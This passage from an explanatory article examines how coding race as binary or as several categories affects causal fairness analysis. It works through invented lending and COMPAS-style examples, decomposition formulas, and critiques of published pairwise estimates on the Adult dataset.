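Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", including names, skin color, speech and neighborhood. An experiment changes one stick at a time, and any worse treatment that results is a form of racial discrimination. Kusner and colleagues similarly call an intervention on race a "notational shortcut" for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible separately even if nobody could make them all at once.

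An analyst who uses a binary coding may assume that the same components of race, such as accent, matter for every non-white group. Accent may affect how a landlord treats an immigrant from Vietnam, for example, but it wouldn't explain why the same landlord rejects a Black applicant who shares the landlord's accent. With several groups, the researcher can choose the components that matter for each one. Some experiments hardly need a racial coding, since a landlord can receive calls in two accents without any mention of race. But the researcher still needs racial categories to explain whose treatment the result represents.

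Changing one stick can also affect the meaning of the bundle. Mossé and colleagues relay a concern that an experiment could send so many résumés from people named Jamal that employers in that city came to understand the name differently. This is unlikely in a small experiment but could matter for a large policy change.

Mossé and colleagues use the bundle idea to answer the argument against race as a cause. They think the argument is mistaken because it puts race and the features that make it up in the same causal model, so they use two models at different levels of detail. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. Its behavior can be explained by the exact shade, such as scarlet, or by the broader color red. Both explanations are correct because the bird responds the same way to every shade. Race can likewise be a cause if the detailed changes that make up a change of race have roughly the same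 effect.

This condition also gives a test for merged groups. "Non-white" works as a single cause of a decision if the result would be about the same whichever non-white group a person belonged to. The category passes for the 1790 law that opened citizenship only to white immigrants, because the law excluded everyone else. It fails in the callback example, where the callback rate was 6% for Black names and 10% for Asian names. "Black" could fail too if employers responded very differently to different Black names. Mossé and colleagues treat whether a category passes as largely an empirical question, though someone must still judge how similar the effects need to be.

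Their approach shows that a causal model can include a socially constructed category, but it doesn't settle which features belong to race or which comparisons are fair. For example, two researchers can use the same method and disagree about whether to hold an applicant's university fixed.

### The gap left after equalizing other conditions

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson argued in 2014 that no reasonable intervention on race exists, but that researchers can ask what would happen if another condition, such as income, were equal across racial groups. When a regression compares racial groups while holding income fixed, they interpret the result as the gap that would remain if the groups had the same incomes.

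The table applies this idea to the earlier loan example, with invented income figures. The last column recalculates each group's approval rate as if 60% of its members had high incomes, the same share as among white applicants.

| Group | Share with high income | Approval rate, high income | Approval rate, low income | Actual approval rate | Rate with white incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
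| Black | 30% | 44% | 24% | 30% | 36% |
| Asian | 80% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| Native American | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Non-white (merged) | 49% | 51% | 24% | 37% | 40% |

Equal incomes would reduce the gap from 10 points to 4 for Black applicants and from 20 to 10 for Native American applicants. But an analyst who merged all the non-white groups would find no remaining gap and might conclude that income explains the whole gap.

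The analyst must also choose whose incomes to use as the standard. If white applicants had the same incomes as Black applicants, their approval rate would be 32.5%, and the remaining gap would be 2.5 points instead of 4. There are two obvious standards with two groups and at least four with four groups. Using the same standard for every group makes the results easier to compare.

The calculation assumes that if more Black applicants had high incomes, the lender would approve them at the same rate as today's high-income Black applicants. That may be wrong if the additional high-income applicants had different savings or debts.

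Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this approach as a test for discrimination because they doubt that results from an imagined world with equal neighborhoods and incomes can show whether a practice is discriminatory in the actual one. The criticism is fair when someone uses the remaining gap to accuse or clear a lender. The low incomes may come from earlier discrimination, and the remaining gap may come from something the analyst didn't measure. But the calculation can still help a government estimate how much a policy that raises incomes might reduce the lending gap. The estimate is more reliable for a modest policy than for one that would transform society.

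### Studying places instead of racial groups

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, which first appeared in August 2025, that fairness research should look beyond individual attributes such as race. They focus on social determinants, the conditions in places and institutions that shape people's lives. School funding in a ZIP code area is one example, but the ZIP code itself is not, because it is only a label for the area.

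This approach meets the requirement for a well-defined change, since a government can, for example, increase school funding by a stated amount. It can also reveal differences within a racial group. Two Black women have the same race and sex in a dataset, but one may live near a good hospital and the other may not.

Racial coding can still affect the results. Tang and colleagues count the racial makeup of a ZIP code area as a social determinant, and calculating it requires choosing racial categories. An area that is half non-white could be half Black or half Asian. Their model of college admissions has only two groups, underrepresented minorities and everyone else, divided between a rich and a poor region. Tang and colleagues assume that applicants from the same region are equally well prepared, on average, whatever their race.

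They argue that correcting for race alone can create new injustices between places. For example, a college that admits more minority applicants could choose mainly those from the rich region, while applicants of every race from the poor region still miss out. If the dataset divided minority applicants into several groups, the analyst could check whether those who benefit all come from one group.

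Existing datasets make this kind of research difficult. Adult has no address information, and Folktables leaves it out of every task except the one on commuting. Causal models usually assume that changing one person's circumstances doesn't affect anyone else. This assumption fails for neighborhoods, because raising one resident's income also raises the neighborhood's average.

Social determinants can't replace race in every test. If an employer rejects one of two equally qualified neighbors because of her name, both applicants have the same school funding and air quality, so data about their area can't reveal the discrimination.

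Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, defends questions about group membership, though not in response to Tang and colleagues. Suk argues that ordinary fairness measures can detect a disparity but can't explain it, even with unlimited data. For example, one group may get an exam question wrong more often because its members know less about the subject or because the wording disadvantages them. A causal model can separate these explanations, but only if it is accurate and the analyst can justify which differences to accept. The two approaches can work together, since differences in school funding might explain why one group knows less.

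### Matching the question to the contrast

Kasirzadeh and Smart want researchers who plan to run any counterfactual test to first explain what they take race to be, whom they consulted and why they hold other features fixed. The table also gives the variable and the contrast for each kind of question.

| Question | What changes | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Would a model score this person differently if their race were different? | Race, and every feature that the causal model treats as depending on it | The person's own group against each other group in turn |
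| Does an employer respond to racial signals in names? | The name on otherwise identical résumés | One named pair, such as Black and white names |
| Do officers treat drivers differently after stopping them? | The race the officer perceives | One named pair, such as drivers perceived as Hispanic and as white |
| Does a landlord respond to a particular racial marker? | One marker, such as accent | Two accents, with the same caller and script |
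| How much of a gap would remain if incomes were equal? | Each group's incomes | Each group, with the reference group's incomes, against the reference group |
| Would better school funding improve outcomes? | Funding per pupil in an area | Two levels of funding for the same area |
| What did a whites-only law do to the people it excluded? | Whether officials classified a person as white | White against non-white |

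## Splitting a disparity into causal effects when race has several values

After choosing a contrast, such as Black against white, an analyst can ask how much of the disparity comes directly from race, how much passes through mediators such as prior arrests, and how much comes from confounders such as age. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, developed a model that divides a disparity into these three parts, and other researchers have since built software on it. The method makes sense only if race can have an effect, which some scholars dispute. Its standard version also assumes that race has two values.

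### The standard fairness model

The standard fairness model sorts the variables in a dataset into four sets:

- the protected attribute, A;
- the confounders, Z;
- the mediators, W;
- the outcome, Y, which can be a real event or a model's prediction.

Race may affect the outcome directly or through the mediators, and the confounders may affect both the mediators and the outcome. Race and the confounders may also be linked by history that the data don't record, such as when different groups moved to a county. The model allows no other unrecorded common causes. For example, no unrecorded factor can affect both a person's arrests and their score.

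The analyst only has to decide which set each variable belongs to. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the main effects do not depend on how the variables within a set affect one another.

They assume a binary attribute "for simplicity". In their COMPAS example, the two groups are white and non-white, the confounders are age and sex, and the mediators are juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. They report that non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to be classed as high-risk. The gap in medium or high scores between the same two groups is 17.4 points, about twice as large, so they probably used a different outcome, such as high scores only or actual reoffending.

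A later example attributes 5.3 points of the 9-point gap to the mediators and 4.3 to the confounders. Together these slightly exceed the gap, which leaves a direct effect close to zero. But the non-white group contains Black, Hispanic and Asian defendants, whose direct effects could have opposite signs.

The division matters in law. Plečko and Bareinboim link the direct effect to disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of their race. They link the other two parts to disparate impact, where a court may accept some causes of a gap as a business necessity. In a hypothetical ruling they wrote about COMPAS, a judge allows the use of age, prior offenses and the charge, but not juvenile offenses or sex.

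A correction can reduce the overall disparity without removing the causal effects that make it up. Plečko and Bareinboim tried three corrections on COMPAS, including reweighing and reject option classification. All three greatly reduced the disparity, but direct, indirect and spurious effects remained and partly canceled each other out.

Related work also uses two groups. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, mostly assume a binary attribute and call generalizations "straightforward". Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, keep the binary assumption while working out which parts of a disparity a fair predictor may reproduce. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, used about 1.5 million artificial causal models, each with a binary protected attribute, to train a model to remove the attribute's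 effects from predictions. An analyst can apply a two-group formula to each pair of races in turn, but FairPFN would need retraining to handle six races at once.

### Definitions and estimation formulas

Suppose a is white and b is Black. Y(b) is the outcome a person would have if they were Black, and W(b) is the mediators, such as an arrest record, that they would have. Y(b, W(a)) is the outcome they would have if they were Black but had the arrest record they would have had if they were white.

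The total variation (TV) is the observed disparity:

TV(a→b) = P(Y = 1 | A = b) − P(Y = 1 | A = a)

The total effect (TE) is the part that race causes, by any route:

TE(a→b) = P(Y(b) = 1) − P(Y(a) = 1)

The spurious effect (SE) is the rest:

SE(a→b) = TV(a→b) − TE(a→b)

The direct effect (DE) changes race but keeps the mediators from group a:

DE(a→b) = P(Y(b, W(a)) = 1) − P(Y(a) = 1)

The indirect effect (IE) changes only the mediators:

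IE(a→b) = P(Y(a, W(b)) = 1) − P(Y(a) = 1)

"Direct" only means that the effect doesn't pass through a recorded mediator. COMPAS did not use race as an input, so any direct effect on its scores must pass through something missing from the analysis.

The direct and indirect effects from a to b generally don't add up to the total effect. The exact relation uses the indirect effect in the opposite direction:

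TE(a→b) = DE(a→b) − IE(b→a)

The analyst first changes the person's race from a to b while holding the mediators at their original values, then changes the mediators to the values they would take under b. The second step changes the outcome by −IE(b→a), which is the mediated part of the total effect.

If the standard fairness model is correct, an analyst can calculate these effects from ordinary rates:

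TE(a→b) = Σ [P(y | b, z) − P(y | a, z)] P(z)

DE(a→b) = Σ [P(y | b, z, w) − P(y | a, z, w)] P(w | a, z) P(z)

IE(a→b) = Σ P(y | a, z, w) [P(w | b, z) − P(w | a, z)] P(z)

Here P(y | b, z) is the outcome rate among people in group b with confounders z. The first sum runs over all values of the confounders, and the other two run over all combinations of confounders and mediators. For example, the total effect compares people of the same age and averages over everyone's ages. The direct effect compares people with the same age and arrest record, and weights the comparisons by how common each record is in group a.

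The invented county below has one mediator and no confounders.

| Group | Share with a prior arrest | High scores, prior arrest | High scores, no prior arrest | High scores overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 40% | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| Black | 60% | 70% | 30% | 54% |

The total effect from white to Black is 0.54 − 0.26, or 0.28. The direct effect is

0.2 × (0.70 − 0.50) + 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.12

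which leaves a mediated part of 0.16. If the analyst starts from Black defendants and uses their arrest rates as weights, the same gap is 0.16 direct and 0.12 mediated. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two directions, which gives 0.14 for each part.

They also prefer effects averaged over one group, because an average over everyone can hide discrimination. In one of their examples, a company is 20 percentage points more likely to hire men than women among younger applicants, and 20 points more likely to hire women among older ones. The average direct effect for all applicants is zero, but the average for women alone shows a disadvantage of 3.6 points because the women are younger on average.

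### What changes with more than two groups

K groups give K(K − 1)/2 pairwise contrasts, which is 10 for the five races in Adult, 15 for the six in COMPAS and 36 for the nine in Folktables. A direct effect depends on its starting group, so each pair has two direct effects, and six races have 30.

The analyst doesn't have to estimate every total effect separately, because total effects add along a chain of groups:

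TE(a→c) = TE(a→b) + TE(b→c)

The rate for group b is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Direct effects and mediated parts don't cancel this way, as the invented county shows.

| Contrast | Total effect | Direct effect | Mediated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Hispanic | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Hispanic to Black | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sum of these two | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| White to Black | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

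The direct effects don't add because the first is weighted by white arrest rates and the second by Hispanic ones. If the analyst uses white arrest rates throughout, the direct comparison between Hispanic and Black defendants is 0.04, and the sum is 0.12, as it should be. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* that direct and indirect effects also add in linear models. In such a model, race makes the same difference to the outcome whatever the person's arrest record.

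Even total effects add only if every contrast averages over the same distribution of confounders. Suppose an analyst keeps only Black and white defendants for one comparison and only Black and Hispanic defendants for the next. The two comparisons average over different age distributions, so their results may not add.

A variable can also be a confounder for one group and a mediator for another. ZIP code, which Plečko and Bareinboim give as an example of a confounder, is at least partly a mediator in a comparison of Black and white borrowers, because segregation has influenced where Black families live. For a group of recent immigrants, the link between ethnicity and ZIP code may come mostly from where they first arrived, which is closer to a confounder. An analyst who treats ZIP code as a confounder for everyone counts the harm that segregation does to Black borrowers as spurious. Sorting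 the variables separately for each contrast avoids this, but then the total effects may no longer add up.

The choice of confounders and mediators can reverse a conclusion. Berarducci and colleagues divided the 19-point income gap between men and women in Adult in two ways. With education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, about 16 points were direct. With native country and relationship as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the total effect fell to half a point and 97% of the gap became spurious, almost all of it through relationship. The relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", so few men and women have the same value and can be compared. When they studied race, they treated relationship as a mediator instead.

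Small groups often lack comparable cases. To calculate a direct effect, the analyst needs an outcome rate in group b for every combination of confounders and mediators found in group a. Suppose the analyst sorts COMPAS defendants by sex, three age bands, three levels of prior offenses and two levels of charge, giving 36 combinations. The eleven Native American defendants can fill at most eleven of these, leaving at least 25 empty. The 509 Hispanic defendants average about 14 per combination.

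An analyst can use fewer variables, but may then leave out a confounder. A regression can fill the gaps by assuming that patterns in larger groups also apply to the small one. The analyst can also compare only the combinations that both groups share, but the result then describes only people with those combinations. With eleven defendants, it may be best to give no estimate.

### How merging groups creates false effects

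Merging groups can produce effects that don't exist for anyone. Suppose a lender ignores where applicants live, and half of its non-white applicants are Asian and half are Black. The mediator is whether an applicant lives in a coastal county, and there are no confounders.

| Group | Share living on the coast | Approved, coast | Approved, inland | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
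| Asian | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Black | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Non-white (merged) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The direct effect relative to white applicants is +0.20 for Asian applicants and −0.20 for Black applicants. The effect through the mediator is zero because living on the coast doesn't change anyone's chance of approval.

In the merged group, however, the coast seems to matter a great deal. Asian applicants make up 90% of the non-white applicants who live there, so the approval rate is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.56. Inland, 90% are Black and the rate is 0.24. The analyst who compares white with non-white applicants calculates a direct effect of

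0.2 × (0.56 − 0.40) + 0.8 × (0.24 − 0.40) = −0.096

and a mediated part of

(0.56 − 0.24) × (0.50 − 0.20) = +0.096

The lender favors Asian applicants, disadvantages Black applicants and ignores whether applicants live on the coast. The analyst would wrongly conclude that it disadvantages non-white applicants by almost 10 points and that living on the coast makes up for it.

Merging Black and Asian applicants gives a direct effect of −0.096, although the separate effects of +0.20 and −0.20 average to zero. The results differ because merging hides a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Being Asian rather than Black makes an applicant more likely to live on the coast and more likely to get a loan. The standard fairness model doesn't allow such a hidden cause, so merging breaks its assumptions even though the data with three groups satisfy them. This is a separate problem from opposite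 gaps canceling when an analyst averages simple rates.

A larger sample wouldn't reduce the error, because it comes from the coding. Averaging the two directions only halves it. The formulas give zero for both parts when non-white applicants are the starting group, so the averages are −0.048 and +0.048.

An analyst also can't detect the mistake from the two-group data. Another lender's non-white applicants might all belong to one group, with approval rates of 56% on the coast and 24% inland. Its merged table would be identical, but −0.096 and +0.096 would be the correct effects.

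Plečko and Bareinboim argue that a hidden common cause of the mediator and outcome can leave the indirect effect undetermined. They illustrate this with two models whose indirect effects are 28% and 4%, and state that both would produce the same data. But the equations they print give total effects of 38% and 24%, so the two models would produce different data. The lending example shows that their general point is still right.

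Merging groups is safe for the direct effect if the groups have the same mix of mediators at each value of the confounders, or if they have the same outcome rates when confounders and mediators are equal. An analyst can check both conditions, but only with the original categories.

COMPAS may meet neither condition. Black defendants had medium or high scores about twice as often as Hispanic defendants. If the two groups' arrest records also differ, the near-zero direct effect estimated for non-white defendants could be wrong even as an average.

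Confounders can cause a similar problem for total effects. If young non-white applicants are mostly Asian and older ones are mostly Black, the makeup of the merged group varies with age. Separate categories reduce these errors but may not remove them, since "Asian" and "white" also combine groups with different histories.

### Pairwise effects in the Adult data

Berarducci and colleagues are among the few to calculate these effects for more than two races. Their software, FairMind, estimates the effects after a user names the outcome, protected attribute, confounders and mediators. A language model then turns the numbers into a written report.

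In the analysis of race and income in the Adult dataset, the confounders were age and native country, and the mediators were hours worked, occupation and relationship. The analysis labeled Black and Indigenous people "protected" and white, Asian and "Other" people "non-protected", then compared each protected group with each non-protected group.

| Contrast, as labeled in their table | Total effect | Direct effect |
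|---|---|---|
| White to Black | −0.040 | −0.070 |
| White to Indigenous | −0.126 | −0.126 |
| Asian to Black | 0.092 | 0.030 |
| Asian to Indigenous | 0.005 | −0.004 |
| Other to Black | 0.095 | 0.027 |
| Other to Indigenous | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| Average | 0.006 | −0.024 |

The total effects range from −0.126 to 0.095 but average only 0.006. Someone who read only the average would conclude that race has almost no effect on income. Berarducci and colleagues warn that effects can cancel out in this way and recommend looking at the individual pairs too.

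The table also shows which effects add along a chain of groups. An analyst can calculate the contrast from Black to Indigenous people by subtracting two contrasts that both start from one of the other three groups. If an effect adds, the result must be the same whichever of the three groups is used.

| Starting group | Black to Indigenous, from total effects | Black to Indigenous, from direct effects |
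|---|---|---|
| White | −0.086 | −0.056 |
| Asian | −0.087 | −0.034 |
| Other | −0.087 | −0.029 |

The total effects agree to within rounding. The direct effects don't, because each starting group has its own mix of hours, occupations and relationships.

It is harder to tell which groups do better. In the text, Black and Indigenous people are the starting groups, but the table lists them as the end groups, and swapping the two reverses every total effect. It is also unclear whether the outcome is high or low income. Berarducci and colleagues define the target as income above $50,000, but their first Adult example measures the probability of low income. For race, they say only that the target is income.

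The −0.040 could therefore mean that Black people have high incomes 4 percentage points less often than comparable white people, or 4 points more often. The first reading fits Ding and colleagues' finding that only about 12% of Black people exceeded Adult's income threshold, compared with 24% of everyone. But it would also mean that Asian people have high incomes 9 points less often than Black people, which is unexpected and which the paper doesn't explain.

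"More often" could be an effect of smoothing. FairMind adds one imaginary record for each possible outcome to every combination, so that none is empty. Suppose 24% of people in every group have high incomes. The smoothed rate is about 25% in a combination with 100 people, averages 33% with four people, and is 50% with none. Small groups have more combinations with few or no people, so they can appear to earn more than large groups even when the true rates are equal.

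The results follow this pattern. By subtraction, the total effect from white is about −0.132 for Asian people and −0.135 for "Other", close to the −0.126 for Indigenous people. These are the three smallest groups in Adult. The Black group is larger, and its effect is only −0.040. Real differences could also produce these numbers, but it would be a coincidence for three such different groups to have such similar effects.

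The analyses of men and women also suggest that smoothing affects the results. The observed income gap doesn't depend on which confounders and mediators an analyst picks, yet it was about 0.19 in the first analysis and 0.174 in the second, which used more variables and so had more combinations with little data. The code is public, so a researcher could check the effect of smoothing by repeating the race analysis with much smaller imaginary counts.

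The paper also gives averages weighted by group size, 0.007 for the total effect and −0.011 for the direct effect. These don't match its formula, which gives about −0.042 and −0.07 with the group shares in Adult's training file. White people make up about 96% of the non-protected set and Black people make up 91% of the protected set, so the white-to-Black contrast should largely determine both averages. The table is therefore good evidence that an average can hide large pairwise effects, but weak evidence about how race affects income.

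### Contrasts, reference groups, averages and bounds

An analyst who has kept the categories separate still has to decide how to report the effects. The table lists the options for the lending example. The last two rows apply when the analyst has only the merged data.

| Method | Direct effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every contrast | White to Asian +0.20, white to Black −0.20, Asian to Black −0.40 | Long tables when there are many groups |
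| White as the reference group | Asian +0.20, Black −0.20 | Leaves out the largest gap |
| Average with equal weights | 0 | Opposite effects cancel |
| Bounds from merged data | −0.40 to +0.42 | Don't show the direction |
| Estimate from merged data | −0.096 | Wrong for both groups and for their average |

Reporting every contrast omits the least information. With six races, a table of 15 total effects is manageable, but 30 direct effects, each with a margin of error, are hard to read. Testing so many effects also produces some false positives.

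Comparing each group with a single reference group shortens the table to five rows for six races. Readers can still find any other total effect by subtraction. They can do the same for direct effects if the analyst uses the reference group's mediators in every comparison, but the results then depend on which group is the reference. In the invented county, the direct gap between Hispanic and Black defendants is 0.04 with white arrest rates and 0.08 with Hispanic arrest rates.

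Plečko and Meinshausen use a baseline group to correct data as well as to describe it. They give a woman with more education than 60% of women the education level of a man with more education than 60% of men. They then adjust her salary in the same way, taking education into account. With several races, an analyst would convert everyone's data to the baseline group's scale. Each person's percentile has to come from their own group. If the analyst merged Black and Hispanic defendants, a Black defendant with a typical record for his group could rank as unusually high-risk in the merged group. Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that nobody can check whether a person would really keep the same rank in another group.

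An average is useful when a single number has to answer a specific question. The weighted version from Berarducci and colleagues is

average = Σ s(a) t(b) × effect from a to b

where s(a) is group a's share of the starting set and t(b) is group b's share of the other set. In the lending example, white applicants are the only starting group. If three-quarters of the non-white applicants were Asian, the average direct effect would be +0.10 instead of zero, although the lender would treat each group exactly as before. As with the mix of names in a résumé experiment, the analyst should publish the weights and explain them.

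Averaging separate estimates is still better than merging the data first, because it doesn't hide a common cause. But the analyst again has to divide the races into two sets. In Adult, Berarducci and colleagues put Asian people in the same set as white people, so their average leaves out any gap between those two groups.

When the data can't settle an effect, an analyst can report bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimate them in four steps:

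1. Find all the causal diagrams that fit the data, including diagrams with hidden common causes.
2. Discard those that contradict what experts know.
3. For each remaining diagram, draw many possible causal models that match the data, and calculate the effect in each.
4. Sort the results and report a range that contains most of them.

In the merged lending data, if non-white applicants had the same chance of living on the coast as white applicants, up to 70% of them might live somewhere other than where they do now. The data don't show whether the lender would approve those people there, so the non-white approval rate could be anywhere from 0% to 82%. The rate for white applicants is 40%, so the direct effect is between −0.40 and +0.42. Assuming that being white never makes anyone more likely to live on the coast narrows the range to between −0.28 and +0.22, so the effect could still be positive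 or negative.

Those bounds are wide because the merged data don't show who is Asian and who is Black, which the lender may already know. If the file records this and the standard fairness model holds, the analyst gets exact effects of +0.20 and −0.20. Bounds are more useful when nobody recorded the missing cause, such as how heavily the police patrol a neighborhood.

Rho and colleagues also tested their method on COMPAS, with race coded as African-American or everyone else. They found a positive spurious effect on the scores of African-American defendants, meaning that part of their higher scores came from confounders. Their method allows for hidden common causes, so it can handle some of the problems that merging groups causes. But "everyone else" combines white, Hispanic and Asian defendants, so the result can't show how African-American defendants compare with any one of these groups.
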